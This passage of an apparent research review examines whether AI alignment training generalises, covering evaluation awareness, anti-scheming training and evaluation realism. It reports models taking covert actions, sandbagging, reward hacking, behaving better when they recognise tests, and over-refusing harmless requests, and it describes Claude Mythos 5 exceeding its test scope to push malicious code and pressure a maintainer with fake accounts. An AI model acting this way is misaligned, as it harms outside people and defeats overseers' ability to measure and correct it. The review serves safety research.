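One of the experiments comes closer to measuring effective robustness. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested both models on health questions, with and without an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser. The instruction lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. If the trait-trained model's score had fallen as much as the baseline's on the logit scale, it would have dropped to about 0.18, so its higher starting score explains only a small part of its lead under the harmful instruction. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the estimate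 assumes a slope of 1 on the logit scale, but the actual score was about 16 points above the estimate, which is a large difference. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

The trait-trained model was also less affected by later fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had undergone no reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the same protection.

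### Methods selected by their scores

Training methods can fit a test too closely even when no test examples are in the training data, because researchers keep the methods that score well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), using AI agents to develop the methods. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods for training small open models to address ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. A separate system scored the results on three to five benchmarks for each problem.

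A method's score on each benchmark was the share of possible improvement it achieved. For example, a model that went from 60% to 80% would score 50%. A geometric mean combined the scores across benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The winning methods' combined scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

The highest-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen methods separately with Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every case, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

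Using several benchmarks was essential because optimising for only one improved in-distribution scores without producing robustness. When agents working on prompt injection (harmful instructions hidden in text that a model processes) optimised for a single benchmark, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Three teams that each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, with average changes close to zero on the tests they hadn't used.

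Chen and colleagues also measured how well benchmark scores predict audit scores. They ranked the methods by benchmark score and audited four of them for each of two problems. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
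| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking made the models much safer in the audit, but moving from there to the top made little difference. With only four methods per problem, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit stops or becomes too small to detect. If the curve flattens, a straight-line baseline would overestimate how safe the highest-scoring models should be.

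Another experiment allows a rare comparison of methods with nearly equal benchmark scores. The researchers repeated the search on two problems, allowing only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method matched the original winner on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmark than the original winner but did worse in the audit. Methods can evidently differ a lot in effective robustness, and in these two cases neither benchmark score nor novelty predicted which method would do better in the audit.

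Making the model stricter was again the easiest way to raise its safety score. In a run that addressed ten problems at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on the researchers' scale, but they rejected it because the model refused harmless requests. The best attempt that passed scored under 22. Such runs also used the Petri audit as the score to improve, so their Petri results are no longer evidence of how the model performs on an unfamiliar test.

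### Reasons, persona or variety

There are at least three explanations for why these methods generalise, and the experiments so far don't separate them well.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model could learn too many different lessons from examples alone. A model that declines to sabotage a rival might have learned to be honest, to avoid getting caught, or to ignore a certain kind of email. An explanation makes the model more likely to learn the intended lesson. The cheese experiment supports this well, as does the fall from 15% to 3% when the honeypot answers included reasons. But detailed subrules also worked, which shows that other additions can narrow down the lesson too.

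Jagadeesh and colleagues favour the explanation that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training selects and strengthens one of them. Rewarding careful medical advice would then strengthen a generally careful character, which would also cheat less when coding. This accounts for the health-only result better than an explanation based on reasons does. It also fits a finding by Kutasov and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A stronger version of the idea, that one character produces all of a model's behaviour, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated.

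Variety in the data is the remaining possible explanation, and it was the main cause of effective robustness in image models. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmlessness training with chats. Behaviour on the honeypot tests improved faster, even though the tools were never useful and the users' messages stayed the same. The failure of single benchmarks also suggests that variety matters. However, OpenAI's health-only model generalised widely, so variety of subject can't be necessary for every gain.

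To test the role of reasons, researchers could train models on three versions of the same answers, with the actions and length held constant. One version would give the right reasons, another would give reasons taken from unrelated scenarios, and the third would give practical details instead. If all three worked equally well, the right reasons would not be the cause of any improvement.

Changing the model's name would help test the persona explanation. If training mainly strengthens the character called Claude, much of the benefit should disappear when a scenario gives the model another name. Reasons the model has learned to apply generally should still help. To test the effect of variety, researchers could keep the number of examples fixed and spread them over one, three or twelve subjects, then do the same with formats such as chats, documents and tool use.

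## Models that recognise a test

A language model may work out from the text that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. An image classifier, by contrast, processes a photograph the same way whether it comes from a test or a customer. If evaluation awareness affects both the ID and the OOD tests, they share a feature that real use lacks, and effective robustness measured on them may not carry over to real use.

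Models seem to distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to the activations of six models. For each model, the best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7. This could partly reflect formatting, as with the probes that identified which dataset a prompt came from. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models put the probability of being in a test at 15% to 55% even when their instructions described real deployment. Text in the style of AI researchers raised that probability by 13% to 27%. Tests that have leaked into the training data are presumably also easier to recognise.

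Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered open models towards or away from test awareness by altering their activations. This significantly changed how safely they behaved, but the effect differed from model to model.

### How recognition can imitate effective robustness

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the cases in a test. It misbehaves at a rate a when it recognises the test and at a rate u when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

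r × a + (1 − r) × u.

In real use the rate will be close to u, provided the model seldom mistakes real use for a test.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it recognises as tests and 20% of the cases it doesn't. It recognises 20% of the cases in an out-of-distribution test of tool use, so its measured misbehaviour rate is 16.4%. Training then raises recognition to 70% without changing either misbehaviour rate. The measured rate falls to 7.4%, although the model misbehaves in real use as often as before.

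Recognising a test will hardly change a model's ID score if the ID test consists of plainly harmful requests that the model refuses anyway. If recognition raises its OOD score, the model rises above the baseline trend, which looks like effective robustness. Comparing models at equal ID scores has the same weakness. Either method needs models that recognise the OOD test about equally often, or some way to correct for the difference. The falls in misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues measured with their honeypots could also be due to models recognising the test.

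### Training against covert actions

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, by using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written set of principles before it acts. Here the principles ruled out covert actions and deception.

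The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, that differed substantially from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal and then applied the same training. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

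The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be an alignment test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers concluded that this awareness might account for part of the improvement.

Test recognition would have to be very common to explain all of the fall in o3's rate of covert action, from 13% to 0.4%. If training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and o3 never acted covertly when it did, then its rate in unrecognised tests must have been at least 13%. The trained model would therefore have to recognise at least 97% of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. That could include recognition that never appears in the written reasoning, so a low rate of stated suspicion wouldn't rule out this explanation.

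The results are still gains in relative robustness, with no baseline trend or matched model to compare them against.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 a model misbehaved towards real people while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into simulated networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

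Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so it could have attacked because it believed everything was part of the exercise. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute by replaying the run. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated replies from the internet, so nothing reached the outside world.

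The statements made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate is above about 86% with 95% confidence. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The team separately asked the model about its situation. After about four added statements, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it kept attacking when it returned to the task. Six of the seven models compared often did the same, although the gap between what they said and did was clear in only three of them when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

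So a test made of questions would have given a very misleading picture of how these models act. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The model described earlier showed a similar pattern after safety training, behaving well in chats and badly with tools. This kind of failure to generalise has nothing to do with a model behaving better because it recognises a test.

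The replays also cast doubt on the model's stated beliefs. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was staged, though many human developers keep such files. All the invalid reasons the team found supported the conclusion that would permit the attack. The team calls this motivated reasoning and suspects that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task. The evidence for that cause is indirect, because the institute doesn't have the details of Anthropic's training.

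### Newer models attack less and suspect more

The team also used a version of Petri, the automated auditor mentioned earlier, to put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target and people outside the exercise whom the model could attack instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

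| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
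| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic is more optimistic and suggests that better training may have contributed.

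A third explanation for a low attack rate is that the model may have been unable to carry out the attack. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score in the table, but it mostly held back because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might score worse.

Recognising a test can even make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were involved. The institute distinguishes this *simulation awareness*, which could inflate measured misbehaviour, from the suspicion that a test is about alignment, which could reduce it. Still, Mythos 5 called real people simulated, so a model's claim that nothing is real isn't much of an excuse for bad behaviour in a test.

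### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the program that simulates the environment drafts several actions, a copy of the model under test criticises their realism, and the simulation continues with the most realistic one. In the second, the model works inside software like that of a real coding agent. Combining the two methods made tests more realistic than using either alone.

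A simulation that is realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Models also sometimes suspect a test in real use. OpenAI found statements of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A fair test would therefore produce about as much suspicion as the use it stands in for, rather than none.

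### Measuring and suppressing recognition

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report how often these appear alongside the safety score. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that analysis of a Mythos model's internals revealed such unstated recognition, along with changes in behaviour. The overview also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

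Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a grader judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made these choices safer, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the safety score, because the formula above requires both r and the difference between a and u.

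A single measure of test recognition may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. Only 1 of 15 correlations between its measures was significant. Two models that score alike on one measure could therefore differ on another.

Steering a model away from awareness gives more direct evidence, because researchers can compare the same model on the same test with and without steering. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect of awareness depends on what kind of test the model suspects, so researchers shouldn't simply minimise the total rate. In that study, models that thought a prompt was a capability test were more likely to comply. If steering removed suspicions of a safety test but left those of a capability test, the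 model could look worse than it would in real use. Steering might also damage the model in other ways, so researchers should check that it doesn't change behaviour on harmless tasks.

### Data from real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI, called deployment simulation, that uses real conversations to avoid most of the clues that a model is being tested. The researchers take conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as in real traffic.

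The team checked such forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by at least half. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

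That result casts doubt on test scores as predictors of real use, but models recognising the test may not be the main reason. Even when models don't recognise the test, prompts selected because older models failed on them are an unreliable guide to newer models, as ImageNet-A was for image classifiers.

Deployment simulation also produces large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including tools that behave differently. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they did better where rates changed a lot.

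The method works better for common misbehaviour in ordinary chats than for rare disasters. A sample of 100,000 conversations will probably miss something that happens once in a million. The method also generates only the next answer, whereas the July attack developed over a long series of actions. Outsiders can't see a company's conversations, but forecasts based on public chat collections were still informative, though weaker.

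### How much recognition could explain

Recognising a test may explain only part of an improvement. The arithmetic used for o3 can also be applied to the Claude models. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and was otherwise as willing to attack as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise at least 99.5% of the runs as tests for the attack rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. At that rate, recognition alone would have cut the attack rate only to about 39%.

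The audits used different scenarios, and the institute's may have been much easier to recognise as tests, so this is a reason to doubt that recognition explains everything, but not an estimate of how much it explains. The newer models also tended to cite scope or harm when they held back, which suggests better judgement. This evidence is weaker, because a model that suspects an alignment test might give the same reasons.

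Splitting the runs by whether the model voiced a suspicion would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model might voice suspicion mainly when the temptation is crude, and crude temptations may be easier to resist. A better experiment would raise and lower recognition in both an older and a newer model, and run them on the same scenarios. If the newer model still attacked much less when neither recognised the test, recognition couldn't explain that difference.

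The same experiment would show whether recognition matters for a given model. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, a and u would be equal, and the number of tests it recognised would not affect its score.
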